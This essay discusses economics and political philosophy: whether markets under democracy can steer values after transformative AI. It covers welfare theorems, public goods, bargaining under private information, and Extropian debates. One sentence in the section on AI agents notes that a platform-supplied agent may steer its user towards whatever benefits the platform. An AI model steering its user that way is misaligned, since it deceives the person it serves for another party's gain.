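# Can markets be relied on to decide which values shape a future transformed by AI?

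## What a market adds up

In a market, people exchange what they own at prices both sides agree to. Markets allocate much of the world's land, labour and machinery, and laws and public budgets allocate most of the rest. Each purchase directs some resource to one use and away from others, so a society's combined purchases do much to determine what it does with its wealth, even if no one chose the overall result.

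While people are poor, most of their wealth goes to food, shelter and other needs that few would dispute. A much richer society has more to decide. Goldstein and Salib estimate in *Liberalism Forever* that growth of 3 per cent a year would make the economy roughly 360 times larger in two centuries, and advanced AI might bring wealth on that scale much sooner. When resources far exceed human needs, someone or something has to decide which ends they will serve. Voters could decide, or a planner, or whoever seizes the resources first. The decision could also be left to property and trade, with each resource going to whoever will pay the most for it.

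Goldstein and Salib, a philosopher and a legal scholar who defend markets under democratic government as the best institutions for the far future, doubt that great abundance would remove the need to choose by giving everyone everything. They argue that even people whose wants are nearly satisfied would still prefer some additional goods to others, and that a growing population could keep consumption per person far below what the total would suggest. Some goals also conflict at any level of wealth, as when people must choose between a reservoir and a village in the same valley.

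Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy at least as much as the industrial revolution did, for instance by doing most human work. In *A Research Agenda for the Economics of Transformative AI*, Brynjolfsson, Korinek and Agrawal (2025) set out what economists would need to study about it. According to Wladawsky-Berger (2025), they count AI as transformative if it multiplies the growth of total factor productivity (the output an economy gets from a given amount of labour and capital) by at least three to five.

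More than 200 economists and AI researchers, including sixteen Nobel laureates, signed Stanford Digital Economy Lab's *We Must Act Now* (2026), a warning that AI could change the economy more than the industrial revolution did and in far less time. In *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI*, Korinek, Jones and colleagues (2026) describe three scenarios in which output in 2030 is 1.6, 8.3 or 32 per cent above its path without AI. They attach no probabilities to these scenarios, and their publisher is an institute of the AI developer Anthropic. Doubters mostly dispute the timing. Moll and Imas (2026) write in *Will AI soon lead to double-digit growth?* that standard growth theory doesn't rule out an explosion, but they think growth above 10 per cent a year is extremely unlikely within ten to fifteen years and find 4 to 5 per cent more reasonable. By their arithmetic, after fifteen years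 a country is twice as rich if it grows at 4.7 per cent a year and ten times as rich if it grows at 16.6 per cent, a rate that would make it a hundred times as rich after thirty.

### Bids, votes and a plot of land

The price of a thing is the amount of money it sells for. A person's willingness to pay for it is the most money she would give up to get it, which depends on her wealth as well as her desire. The two differ for nearly every buyer. In an open auction, bidding stops when only one bidder is left, so the winner pays little more than the runner-up was willing to pay. Her gain is the difference between that price and the most she would have paid. Shops and stock exchanges sort buyers in a similar way. When people want more of a good than sellers offer at the current price, the price rises, and the buyers with the lowest willingness to pay drop out first.

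Suppose a town is selling a vacant plot, and five residents care how it is used. One wants a workshop, which is worth $100 to her. The other four want a garden, which is worth $15 to each of them. The workshop wins at auction, because the four neighbours would bid at most $60 together. In a majority vote, the garden wins by four to one. A ballot records which use a person prefers, while a bid also records how strongly they prefer it. But a bid measures that strength in money, which some people can part with more easily than others.

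Economists commonly judge such outcomes by two standards. An allocation is Pareto efficient if no change would make anyone better off without making someone else worse off. If only the use of the plot can change, both uses are efficient, because switching from garden to workshop hurts four people and switching from workshop to garden hurts one. Once money can also change hands, the garden is no longer efficient. The workshop's owner could pay each of the garden's four users $20 to give it up, $80 in all, which would leave her $20 better off and each of them $5 better off. If the plot were already a workshop, the four could not pay her to give it up, since she would want at least $100 and they would offer at most $60 in total.

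The cost-benefit test, which economists also call the Kaldor–Hicks criterion, does not require the payment to be made. It ranks one use above another if the people who gain could compensate the people who lose and still be ahead. The workshop passes by $40 ($100 against $60) even if the neighbours receive nothing. An auction would not pay them directly, because the winner pays the town, not the people she outbid. Her payment does not affect the result of the test, because it is a loss to her and an equal gain to the town.

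So a project can pass the cost-benefit test and still leave four out of five people worse off. The usual defence is that a society applies the test to many projects, and most people gain more than they lose over the long run. That holds only if different people lose each time. If the same people keep losing, perhaps because they have less money to bid with, the defence gives them no reason to accept the results.

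### When no single bid is high enough

Now let the garden be worth $30 to each of the four neighbours and leave everything else as it was.

| Worth of the garden to each neighbour | Total for the workshop | Total for the garden | Auction, each bidding alone | Cost-benefit test | Majority vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| $15 | $100 | $60 | Workshop | Workshop | Garden |
| $30 | $100 | $120 | Workshop | Garden | Garden |

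The garden's benefits have doubled and now exceed the workshop's, but the auction has the same result because no single bidder for the garden will offer more than $30. To win, the four would have to bid together, each putting in a little over $25.

Two features of the garden make it hard for the neighbours to outbid the workshop. One neighbour can enjoy it without using it up for the rest, and if it has no fence, none of them can keep the others out. Something with both features is called a public good. Because each neighbour will enjoy the garden whoever pays for it, each has a reason to understate what it is worth to her. If one of them claims it is worth only $11 to her, the other three can still bring the bid to $101 by paying their full $30 each, and she gets a garden worth $30 to her for $11. If a second neighbour does the same, the group can raise at most $82, and the workshop gets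 the plot.

If the garden had a gate, a business could buy the land for a little over $100, charge each of the four residents $28 and collect $112. Markets supply many shared things this way, including cinemas and toll roads. But the gate would also keep out a fifth resident who values the garden at $10, even though her visit would take nothing from anyone.

The gap between single bids and total benefit grows with the number of people who benefit. Something worth $1 to each of a million people is worth $1 million in all, but nobody acting alone would bid more than $1 for it. Goldstein and Salib are more hopeful about large populations because everyone can use a scientific discovery without depleting it, so the more people there are, the less each has to contribute to pay for one. This is true, but it helps only if there is a way to collect the contributions, and they accept that some cases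 will still need subsidies, patents or prizes.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on someone outside the deal. If one neighbour bought the plot and planted the garden herself, the other three would get $90 worth of enjoyment without paying. She would have no reason to count that $90 in her bid, so she would stop at $30. Harms go uncounted in the same way. If the garden were no longer on offer and the workshop's noise cost each of the four neighbours $30, the town and the buyer could still agree on any price up to $100, even though the sale would do $120 of damage for a $100 benefit. The textbook remedy is a Pigouvian tax, named after the economist Arthur Pigou, which charges the buyer for the harm. A $120 tax would stop this sale. Goldstein and Salib give the carbon tax as a real example, and they expect AI to make such harms much easier to measure.

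Economists call it a market failure when some condition, such as monopoly or an unpriced harm, keeps trade from reaching a Pareto efficient allocation. Selling the plot for a workshop is a small example if the garden is worth $30 to each of the four neighbours. They could pay $26 each, giving the workshop's owner $104 for the land, and all five people would be better off. The only obstacle is that the neighbours cannot get the money together.

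### Three claims about markets

People who praise markets may mean that markets satisfy wants efficiently, that market outcomes are good, or that market prices forecast what will happen. These claims are easy to confuse, but the evidence for each is different.

The claim about efficiency concerns how well trade meets people's existing wants, given the money they have to spend. Economists have proved a version of it for competitive markets without market failures, and the example of the plot shows one way it can fail. AI has reopened an old argument about whether central planning could be more efficient. Agrawal, Brynjolfsson and Korinek report in their *Introduction for “The Economics of Transformative AI”* that Brynjolfsson and Hitzig find AI could make central decisions more efficient than markets if it could gather and process enough local knowledge. Goldstein and Salib reply that some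 of this knowledge may not exist until people face actual prices and choose. The dispute matters for how an economy should be run, but it has little bearing on whether the wants deserve to be satisfied, since a planner who met the same wants more efficiently would direct resources to much the same ends.

Concluding that an efficient outcome is good requires a premise from ethics. If the $100 bidder wanted the plot for dogfights instead of a workshop, and all the bids stayed the same, the auction and the cost-benefit test would give the same results. One premise that would be enough is that a person's life goes well to the extent that she gets what she wants. Goldstein and Salib point out that the economic theorems use "welfare" in roughly this sense, since they concern what people are disposed to buy and not, for example, how much pleasure it gives them. A hedonist, who thinks pleasure is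 what counts, can therefore accept that a market is efficient and still think its results are poor. Goldstein and Salib also concede that if welfare consists in things such as pleasure, art or friendship, a society permanently attached to the wrong values could have efficient markets and low welfare.

Goldstein and Salib's second defence of markets and democracy is comparative. They argue that even if these institutions achieved only 10 per cent of the value that is physically possible, they would remain the right ones so long as no others would achieve more. In *Better Futures*, MacAskill (2025) puts humanity's chance of surviving this century above 80 per cent, but thinks a future in which it survives should be expected to be less than 10 per cent as good as the best feasible one. Both claims could be right, because markets under democratic government might beat every rival and still leave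 most of the possible value unrealised. In that case, it would be worth asking what could improve on them.

Forecasting depends on beliefs more than on wants. The price of a share or an insurance contract reflects what traders expect, and someone who learns something early can profit by trading on it, which moves the price towards the new information. The price of the plot can also contain a forecast, for example if it doubles on a rumour that a railway station is coming. The rumour may be false, but even if it is true and the price was a good guide to what would be built, the price doesn't show whether the town should have wanted the station.

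It can be hard to tell whether a market's forecast is any good, as the share prices of AI companies show. In *bubbel trubbel*, Krugman (2026) published a November 2026 conversation with the economists Jared Bernstein and Jason Furman. Krugman was unsure whether the prices were a bubble, and Bernstein said they probably were. Furman changes his mind from day to day, although he noted that keeping his savings in a global stock fund implies a bet that they are not. Even if the prices turn out to be exactly right, they will have predicted only how much money the companies make, and the companies could make it by serving almost any set of ends. Accurate prices also wouldn't show that the economy was efficient, because investors can correctly value a polluting factory whose accounts leave out the harm to people downwind.

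## The argument for relying on markets

In August 2026 Goldstein and Salib published what is probably the strongest current case for relying on markets far into the future. They defend markets under democratic government, a view they call long-term liberalism, and they mean it to apply even after transformative AI has remade the economy and people or machines have settled much of space. (Schmidt (2023), in *The Freedom of Future People*, had already used the name for a different view, that the freedom of people now and in the far future should be a central political goal.) Their claim is about institutions and leaves open what a good future would contain. They accept that this question is hard to answer clearly, and think it may matter more to pick institutions that steer towards good outcomes than to imagine the best outcome in advance.

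Goldstein and Salib take the standard arguments for markets and for democracy, identify what each one assumes, and ask whether AI, an explosion of industrial growth or the settlement of space would make those assumptions false. For markets, they examine the arguments that prices bring together scattered information, that trade allocates goods efficiently and that competition rewards invention. They conclude that most of the case for markets still holds and that parts of it get stronger. In an interview with the research organisation Forethought, they said their null hypothesis was that today's institutions may already hold most of the answers. That puts the burden of proof on anyone who expects the far future to be different. This approach will satisfy readers who think markets serve good ends today, but it shows readers who doubt this only that markets may continue to fall short.

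Goldstein and Salib compare present worries about AI with Karl Marx's forecast for industrial capitalism. Marx saw real forces in his time, including downward pressure on wages and the accumulation of capital, and projected them forward to a crisis that called for a different economic system. Instead, wages rose far above their level in his day, and by their account inequality fell and political power spread more widely. Marx had not foreseen how institutions would respond. Property and contract drove growth, democratic governments built welfare states, and new kinds of work appeared that no one could have described in advance.

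The comparison shows the risk of projecting a trend while assuming that institutions will not change. But it is only one case, and the workers in it had labour that employers needed and, eventually, votes. If AI takes over most work, workers may have only their votes.

### Democratic correction

Goldstein and Salib defend markets combined with government intervention, which produced the welfare state. They expect elected governments to break up monopolies, tax pollution, pay for public goods and move money from rich to poor. One reason is selectorate theory, a model in political science in which a leader stays in power by satisfying a group of supporters just large enough to keep her there. A dictator who depends on a few hundred officers can buy their support with private favours, but favours for half the voters would cost too much, so a leader who needs that many supporters provides roads,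 schools and research instead.

Another reason is that elections correct mistakes. Voters need only notice that things are going badly and remove the people in charge, even if they don't know which policy is best. Goldstein and Salib also draw on a model by the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson, in which a rich elite faces a poor majority that may revolt. The elite could promise to share its wealth, but the poor expect it to break the promise once the danger has passed. Giving the poor the vote makes the promise believable, because a vote is hard to take back. This mechanism needs some continuing threat of revolt, and Goldstein and Salib say it is hard to tell whether new technology would raise or lower that threat.

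All of these mechanisms depend on who can vote. If every AI had a vote, and anyone could produce AIs that shared her opinions, whoever bought the most computing power would win. Elections would then work like auctions, and could not correct the results of other auctions. Goldstein and Salib suggest remedies such as capping the AIs' share of the total vote, or denying the vote to AIs that only do what their owners want. In the Forethought interview they also discussed how AI could make autocracy more competitive, since a ruler with loyal AI officials and soldiers would no longer need a coalition of human supporters.

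### Scattered knowledge

The argument about information comes from the economist Friedrich Hayek's 1945 article *The Use of Knowledge in Society*. As Acemoglu (2023) summarises it, Hayek held that no central authority could adequately collect and process individuals' scattered knowledge of preferences, priorities and productivity. Prices let people act on this knowledge without anyone having all of it. If a copper mine floods, copper becomes more expensive, and a builder on another continent switches to plastic pipe without needing to know about the flood. This leaves more copper for buyers who find it harder to replace, or who simply have more money.

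Some of this knowledge is tacit, meaning that people use it without being able to put it into words. A tenant may not know how much extra rent she would pay for a quieter street until she has to choose between two flats. She could only guess if a planner sent her a questionnaire, but a landlord who advertised both flats would see which she chose. Goldstein and Salib cite the Soviet Union, whose planners struggled to send labour and capital to their most valuable uses, as evidence of what happens without prices. The Soviet record is evidence against planning with twentieth-century tools, and AI might provide better ones.

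### The two welfare theorems

The efficiency argument rests on two theorems about competitive equilibrium. In a competitive equilibrium, everyone buys the best combination of goods they can afford at the going prices, and supply equals demand. According to the first welfare theorem, such an equilibrium is Pareto efficient.

The proof is short if we treat the stock of goods as fixed. Suppose someone could rearrange the goods so that one person was better off and nobody was worse off. The person who gains must receive a bundle that costs more than she could afford, or she would have bought it already. Everyone else's new bundle must cost at least as much as their old one, because otherwise they could have bought something slightly better with the money left over. Together, the new bundles therefore cost more than the old ones. But they contain the same goods at the same prices, so the two totals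 must be equal, which means no such rearrangement is possible.

The proof assumes that no buyer or seller is big enough to set prices, that everything people care about has a price, and that people know what they are buying. A monopoly violates the first assumption, and unpriced noise from a workshop violates the second. Goldstein and Salib accept that the assumptions never hold perfectly, so they treat market failure as the crucial long-term issue.

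By the second welfare theorem, an economy can reach any Pareto efficient allocation through competitive trade if the government first redistributes starting wealth in the right way. This matters because an allocation can be efficient even when one man owns nearly everything, since any gift to the others would leave him with less. With the right transfers, a society could reach a fairer efficient outcome through trade. But the transfers must be lump sums, which people cannot change by working less or hiding wealth, and real taxes rarely meet that condition.

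The second theorem also assumes there are no large economies of scale, but AI has them. Shahidi, Rusak and colleagues (2025), in *The Coasean Singularity*, note that developers pay high fixed costs to train the large models behind AI agents, while software costs almost nothing to copy. A developer that charged only the cost of one more use would never recover the cost of training. It has to charge more, so some people who would have paid the cost of their own use will go without.

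Both theorems take technology as given. The remaining argument for markets is that they improve technology, because firms profit from finding better methods and lose customers if they stagnate. Goldstein and Salib acknowledge that useful discoveries might one day run out, and the case for markets would then depend only on information and efficiency.

### Six premises

Nothing so far shows that markets would direct a vast automated economy towards good ends. Goldstein and Salib don't set out an argument for that premise by premise, but a full one would need something like these six:

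1. Everyone whose interests count can bid, with a weight that tracks her stake in the outcome.
2. Later people's interests reach today's prices.
3. What people buy tracks what is good.
4. People who share a value can pay for it jointly.
5. Competition leaves owners free to act on their values.
6. Human claims to property stay enforceable and keep directing what the economy produces.

The sale of the vacant plot shows why several of these are necessary. A child who would have played in the garden had no money to bid, and neither did anyone who might move to the town in fifty years. Barrett and Schmidt, in *Longtermist political philosophy*, observe that future people cannot represent themselves in markets or politics, so they depend on someone alive today who cares about them or hopes to profit from them. The possible dogfights show that people may buy things that aren't good, and the lost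 garden shows that people who share a value may fail to pay for it together.

The last two premises concern what happens over time. If an owner spends half her profits on her ideals, her wealth may grow more slowly than that of a rival who reinvests everything, until the rival owns most of the economy. The value of her shares also depends on courts and governments enforcing her rights as a shareholder. Even if those rights are secure, she has little influence over what the economy produces if AIs with their own goals do most of the buying and deciding.

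Because Goldstein and Salib pair markets with democracy, their conclusion can still hold if one premise is false. A government can tax the rich to give the poor more to bid with, and it can make everyone contribute to shared goods such as a garden. Democracy helps less where it has the same flaw as the market. People who buy bad things may also vote for them, and future people can neither spend nor vote. If human property claims stopped being enforceable, human votes might not count for much either.

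### Beating the alternatives

A defender of markets can also give up some of the premises and argue that every rival would do worse. Goldstein and Salib illustrate this with a criticism of viatopia, MacAskill's name for a society whose expected value is at least half that of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. They imagine a small group with good morals who try to seize power and end democracy. The group has a 20 per cent chance of succeeding, which would produce 50 per cent of the physically possible value. If failure is worth nothing, the expected result is 10 per cent. Markets and democracy would reach 45 per cent for certain. Goldstein and Salib prefer markets and democracy, even though 45 per cent falls short of viatopia and the coup offers a chance of reaching it.

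The figures are invented, and the comparison is sensitive to them. To beat a guaranteed 45 per cent, the coup would need more than a 90 per cent chance of success. If markets and democracy achieved only 15 per cent, it would need more than a 30 per cent chance. So the six premises still matter to the comparative defence, because the worse markets are at finding good ends, the easier they are to beat.

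Comparing markets with a coup is also an easy test. Goldstein and Salib themselves describe many of MacAskill's concrete proposals as liberal, including guarding against AI-enabled coups and extending the rule of law to space. A harder test would compare today's mixture of markets and government with other mixtures, such as one with wider ownership of AI companies or one with more public spending, because showing that dictatorship is worse doesn't help us choose among them.

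Their reply to the long reflection is stronger. Toby Ord and MacAskill have suggested that humanity should first make itself safe, then spend perhaps centuries working out what is valuable before doing anything irreversible. Goldstein and Salib answer that even modest growth would transform the economy within two centuries, so reflecting before that transformation would mean stopping growth. They ask whether that would require bans on AI development and space settlement. If the reflection can instead happen while the economy grows, they think liberal societies have been doing it for centuries.

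### Could an AI planner replace prices?

Hayek's objection to planning concerned what planners could know, and AI may change that. In *AI's Use of Knowledge in Society*, Brynjolfsson and Hitzig (2025) describe two ways powerful AI favours central control. It can codify tacit local knowledge, and it can process far more information. Once a system has recorded what an experienced machinist knows about her machines, head office no longer has to leave decisions about them to her. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig predict larger firms, more concentrated industries and less autonomy for local managers. They find the early evidence largely consistent with this, but they also discuss conditions that would still favour decentralisation.

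A large firm plans internally, however, but unlike a planned economy it still buys its materials, sells its products and watches its rivals' prices in a market. Evidence that firms are growing would show that AI is extending planning inside a market, but it would not show that planners could do without one.

Goldstein and Salib's reply depends on the difference between gathering information and eliciting it. A planner gathers information when she combines records that already exist, such as stock levels and delivery times, and computers have made this much easier. She elicits information when she gets people to reveal or work out something that no record contains. Prices elicit information by making people give up one thing to get another. Hayek went further in 1968 and proposed that some of this information does not exist until people face prices.

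AI may be better at eliciting preferences than this suggests. Shahidi and colleagues imagine a house-hunting assistant that notices its client keeps favouring homes with large windows near parks, and infers a taste for greenery and natural light that she never mentioned. But the assistant learns this by watching her choose among houses on the market. A planner who abolished prices would have to rely on old evidence about what people were willing to give up, and that evidence would become less reliable as tastes and products changed. The planner could update it by offering samples of people real choices at trial prices, but that would mean running a small market.

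Goldstein and Salib add that even a perfect planner would have little to offer. A superintelligent AI with all the information it needed, and no aim but to maximise social welfare, could improve on a market without failures only by being cheaper to run. Such a market would already be Pareto efficient, and lump-sum transfers could produce whichever distribution the AI chose. This argument compares a flawless planner with a flawless market, but any real planner or market would have faults. They also argue, more practically, that no one can base policy on the assumption that an AI ruler will be perfect. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig warn that centralised economic power can lead to centralised political power. An AI that could plan an economy well would increase that danger.

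### Would AI agents bargain every inefficiency away?

AI could also leave markets in place and make bargaining cheaper. In *The Problem of Social Cost* (1960), the economist Ronald Coase considered what would happen if people could bargain over harms at no cost. The noisy workshop described earlier is worth $100 to its owner and does $120 of harm to the four neighbours. If the neighbours have a legal right to quiet, the owner would have to pay them at least $120 for permission, which is more than the workshop is worth to her. If she has a right to make noise, the neighbours can pay her $104 to stop, at $26 each. The noise stops in both cases, and the law only determines whether the neighbours have to pay for it. According to the Coase theorem, people reach an efficient outcome whoever holds the rights at the start, as long as those rights are clear and bargaining costs nothing.

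In practice, bargaining is costly because someone has to find the other parties, agree terms, write a contract and check that everyone keeps to it. Shahidi and colleagues point out that AI agents, programs that act on a person's behalf, could do much of this very cheaply. An agent can pursue many negotiations at once and doesn't lose patience, so it could start negotiating a summer rental a year and a half ahead. Goldstein and Salib cite Shahidi and colleagues' chapter for the idea of a Coasean singularity, in which people bargain away any inefficient allocation and the main question left is who starts with what.

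The chapter is more cautious, and its title puts a question mark after that phrase. Shahidi and colleagues write that AI agents are "not guaranteed to make markets more efficient", and they leave superintelligence out of their analysis. When applying for a job takes no effort, employers may receive so many applications that they find it harder to pick the right person. Sellers may disguise their prices in more elaborate ways to thwart agents that compare them. An agent supplied by a shopping platform may steer its user towards whatever benefits the platform, and a buyer's own agent may withhold information to get a better price.

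If bargaining did become costless, one of Goldstein and Salib's own arguments would be weaker. They oppose dividing the resources of space equally among all people, partly because scattered ownership makes it expensive to assemble a usable whole and lets individual owners hold out for more. Both problems are bargaining costs, and without them the resources should reach efficient uses whoever owned them first. Equal division would then mainly change who got rich.

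### Why private information still gets in the way

Even when negotiation is easy, private information can prevent trades that would benefit both sides. Myerson and Satterthwaite (1983), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Bilateral Trading*, studied a simple deal between a seller who owns one object and a buyer who may want it. Each knows what the object is worth to her but has only a probability distribution for what it is worth to the other. An ideal procedure would meet four conditions: the object changes hands exactly when the buyer values it more, each party does best by being honest if the other is honest, neither expects to lose by taking part, and no outsider has to put in money. They proved that no procedure can meet all four if the two ranges of possible values overlap and every value within them is possible.

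The result covers haggling, auctions and every other set of bargaining rules. For any bargaining game, one can imagine a broker who asks both parties for their true values and then plays the game as they would have played it themselves. If either party could gain by lying to the broker, she could have gained by playing the original game differently. A proof that no such broker can succeed therefore applies to every bargaining game.

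Suppose the buyer's and seller's values are independent, and each is equally likely to be anything from $0 to $100. The buyer values the object more half the time, by about $33.33 on average, so the possible gains from trade average about $16.67 per meeting. A broker could make both parties honest by charging the buyer the seller's stated value and paying the seller the buyer's stated value. Each party's statement would then affect whether the trade happens, but not the price that party faces. But in every trade the seller would receive more than the buyer paid, and an outsider would have to supply the difference. On average, this subsidy would equal the entire gains from trade, and Myerson and Satterthwaite show that no smaller subsidy would be enough.

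Without a subsidy, the best the buyer and seller can do is trade only when the buyer's value exceeds the seller's by at least 1/4. They can achieve this with a simple game in which each names a price and, if the buyer's is higher, they trade at the average of the two. In equilibrium, a seller with value *s* asks for 2*s*/3 + 1/4, and a buyer with value *b* offers 2*b*/3 + 1/12. If the object is worth $40 to the seller and $60 to the buyer, the seller asks for $51.67 and the buyer offers $48.33, so they don't trade and miss a combined gain of $20. If it is worth $70 to the buyer, she offers $55 and they trade at $53.33.

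Kang and Vondrák (2019), in *Fixed-Price Approximations to Optimal Efficiency in Bilateral Trade*, put the gains from this best feasible procedure at 9/64, about 84 per cent of what is possible. They compare this with the 75 per cent captured by a fixed price of 1/2 that both parties can only accept or refuse.

| Procedure | Worthwhile trades made | Average gain per meeting | Share of possible gains |
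|---|---|---|---|
| Trade whenever the buyer values the object more (needs a subsidy of $16.67 per meeting) | 100% | $16.67 | 100% |
| Best procedure without a subsidy | 56% | $14.06 | 84% |
| Fixed price of $50 | 50% | $12.50 | 75% |

The best procedure without a subsidy loses 44 per cent of the worthwhile trades but only 16 per cent of the gains, because the trades it loses are the least valuable.

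Bargaining can fail because each side knows something the other doesn't and can profit by hiding it. Cheap computation doesn't solve this, because Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem already assumes that both parties reason perfectly. A cleverer agent would only work out the best exaggeration faster. AI could help if it made private values public, perhaps by letting agents inspect one another's instructions. But a seller who would accept $40 has a reason to refuse inspection, unless buyers take a refusal as a sign that she would accept little. Goldstein and Salib state Coase's result for a world of perfect information as well as costless bargaining, so Myerson and Satterthwaite's theorem doesn't contradict them, but it does show how much depends on perfect information.

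The obstacle is smaller in some settings. If the seller's value were certain to be below $50 and the buyer's above it, a price of $50 would always work. Kang and Vondrák confirm that the losses vanish as the number of buyers and sellers grows, so private information should do little harm in a market for wheat or steel. Figueroa (2026), in *Efficient Mechanisms for Multi-Asset Bilateral Trading*, finds that when two parties each own one of a pair of assets that are worth more together, the value of completing the pair can be enough to overcome the problem. The theorem matters most when a few parties bargain over something with no close substitute, as two governments might over a river.

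Larger numbers are less help with public goods. Myerson and Satterthwaite cite work by the economists Jean-Jacques Laffont and Eric Maskin, who found that efficiency and voluntary participation can be incompatible there too. Each neighbour's AI agent would have the same reason as the neighbour herself to understate what the garden is worth to her. But Myerson and Satterthwaite also cite Claude d'Aspremont and Louis-André Gérard-Varet, who showed that a procedure can be efficient without a subsidy if it is allowed to leave some people expecting to lose. Those people would stay out if they could, so the procedure has to be compulsory. Governments already compel people in this way when they pay for a garden out of taxes, since a resident who would rather keep her money must still pay her share.

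## Market order in transhumanist writing

Thirty-five years before Goldstein and Salib, a small group of transhumanists defended markets for the far future. Transhumanists want people to use technology to change human nature, so that they might live for centuries, think faster or move their minds into computers. The group called themselves Extropians, after "extropy", their word for intelligence, vitality and the capacity for growth. They thought nobody could know in advance which changes to human beings would turn out well, and they trusted free people trading with one another to find out.

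Their leading thinker was the philosopher Max More, who edited the magazine *Extropy*. In *Order Without Orderers*, More (1991) based the case on spontaneous order, an idea he took from Hayek. A spontaneous order is a social pattern that arises from many separate choices under general rules, without a designer. More extended the term to crystals and living species as well as languages and markets. He contrasted these with constructed orders, such as a car or the legal structure of a corporation. He wrote that both kinds have their place, since an essay, for example, needs someone to organise it. But he thought whole societies do best as spontaneous orders with many constructed ones inside them.

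In More's account, a market has no purpose of its own but lets any number of people pursue theirs. It produces order only if people follow the right rules, which for him meant private property, starting with each person's ownership of herself. He wanted force used only against theft, assault, fraud and other violations of people's rights. He treated pollution as a matter for property law too, and the Ottawa Citizen (1995) reported that his answer to environmental worries was to privatise the air. Goldstein and Salib, by contrast, leave such problems to elected governments.

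More then applied the argument to human enhancement. He wanted to abolish the laws and agencies that restrict experiments with transformative technologies, beginning with the Food and Drug Administration, the US agency that approves medicines. He argued that because governments had failed at planning industry, they would also fail at planning how people should change. In his view, if individuals try different paths and leave one another alone, some will discover things that no committee would look for, and trade gives them a reason to share what they find.

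This argument relies on trial and error, so it works best when errors are easy to see. If a treatment shortens people's lives, others will notice and stop buying it. An error is harder to spot when the treatment changes what people want. Someone who has altered her own desires may be delighted with a result she would earlier have refused to pay for, and her later purchases will reflect only her new desires.

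### From "Spontaneous Order" to "Open Society"

The Extropians kept a short list of shared principles, which More revised several times. In an exchange with More in August 1996, a subscriber to the group's mailing list recalled that the 1991 principles had included "Cooperative Diversity" and had not mentioned spontaneous order. By version 2.6 of *The Extropian Principles*, dated January 1996, "Spontaneous Order" was one of five principles. More (1996) wrote there that the free market embodies this principle, although no pure free market yet exists. He also named democracy, along with tribalism, feudalism and authoritarianism, among the systems that society was evolving away from.

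On 19 August 1996 More announced that he would drop the principle, a change he had been considering for more than a year. He said that most people found the idea hard to understand, and that it might suggest Extropians liked every spontaneous order and everything such orders produced. He planned to replace it with "Self-Ownership", but version 3.0 of *The Extropian Principles* (More, 1998) replaced it with "Open Society" and added a separate principle of "Self-Direction". *Principles of Extropy* (More, 2003) kept both.

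More also rewrote several passages about markets elsewhere in the document.

| Subject | Version 2.6 (1996) | Version 3.0 (1998) |
|---|---|---|
| Kind of environmentalism | Rational and market-mediated | Rational and non-coercive |
| What encourages people to conserve resources | The market price system | An effective economic system |
| What can remove resource constraints | New technologies together with a free market | New technologies and the opening of space |
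| Status of markets | The free market embodies one of the five principles | No economic structure is an ultimate end |

The phrase "open society" is best known from the philosopher Karl Popper, whose book *The Open Society and Its Enemies* was added to the recommended reading in version 3.0. More now wanted a society in which people can criticise, experiment and leave, and he favoured whichever laws and policies best kept it open and progressing. *On Max More's Extropianism* describes the change as a move from a libertarian orientation to a liberal one. He still opposed central control and preferred exchange to compulsion. But markets had become a means to an open society, so evidence that another arrangement kept society more open would now count against them.

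### The exchange of July 1996

More's announcement followed several weeks of argument on the mailing list. On 27 July Ben Goertzel (1996), an AI researcher then at the University of Western Australia, questioned why Extropians tied advanced technology to libertarian politics. He pointed out that nobody designed the state from outside, so it is as much a self-organised structure as the market. He also warned that free markets don't seem to stay free and tend to drift into monopoly or oligopoly, citing Microsoft's dominance of software. He wanted some overall structure that would keep experiments going and prevent both repressive governments and repressive companies from emerging.

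One company's dominance doesn't show that free markets generally end in monopoly, and Goertzel offered that view only as a personal opinion. Still, his warning exposed a gap in More's position. If the law may use force only against violations of rights, it is hard to see how it could break up a company that won its customers honestly. The first welfare theorem doesn't cover a market with one dominant seller either.

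Early on 29 July Goertzel objected to another subscriber's claim that when things repeatedly reorganise and compete, the resulting order is likely to be good in some sense. He used terms from dynamical systems, the mathematics of how things change over time. A marble released anywhere inside a bowl comes to rest at the bottom. The bottom is an attractor, and the starting points that lead to it are its basin. If a society ends up with a certain kind of market from many different starting points, that market is an attractor with a large basin. Goertzel complained that the claim defined such attractors as good. Some may be good, he wrote, but others may be persistent and bad, like a person's delusions. A defender of the claim would need to define "good" separately and then show why societies tend to settle into good states.

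Max More then joined the discussion, replying to another message in which Goertzel compared this attitude with the optimism of Voltaire's Dr Pangloss. More denied claiming that free markets choose the best result, but wrote that they choose better results than any other known system would. He did not see "any way of determining what a good result is" except through the free choices of individuals contracting with one another. He then asked what Goertzel would put in place of markets, arguing that better informed and more rational buyers would improve a market but would not be an alternative to one.

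More was right to ask, because Goertzel's proposed structure was too vague to compare with anything. But the phrase "any other known system" allows for a better system that nobody has tried. Goertzel had already written that the governments people know are not a representative sample of possible governments, and that they may all be meaningless after two centuries of drastic technological change.

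The dispute about the state continued into August. On 11 August More wrote that spontaneous processes may produce governments that are not themselves spontaneous orders. He added that property rights and prices order a market, but he was unsure what rules would do the same for the growth of governments. He likewise described corporations as planned structures that the market produces. Three days later Daugherty (1996), in *Spontaneous Order*, argued that every real government is a spontaneous order, because each group's plan for society collides with the others' and the result is one nobody planned. Peter McCluskey (1996) responded to More's doubt about rules by asking what rules govern the evolution of wings. He saw no reason to expect clear or simple rules, beyond the tendency of whatever reproduces to take over.

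McCluskey's question left More with an awkward choice between two definitions of spontaneous order. If the term covers anything that grows without a designer, it includes governments, so calling something spontaneous gives no reason to favour it. Limiting the term to orders based on property and consent does favour markets, but More would then have to defend property and consent. The comparison with crystals and ecosystems would no longer help him, because neither involves consent.

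### Does free choice reveal what is good, or define it?

More's remark about determining a good result is ambiguous, because "determine" can mean either to find out or to settle. If free contracts settle what is good, a result is good because people freely agreed to it. Markets would then beat planners by definition, since only free agreement would count as success, and Goertzel's complaint would be justified.

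More's other statements don't fit that reading. He thought markets would work better if people were better informed and more rational, which implies that poorly informed choices can fall short of some standard. In another message he wrote that the definition of a spontaneous order doesn't include being desirable, and that Extropians need not judge all such orders good. Version 3.0 went further and defended a system in which people may try any idea with the consent of those involved, even when Extropians think the choice mistaken or foolish. Calling a free choice foolish assumes that its wisdom depends on something other than its having been freely made.

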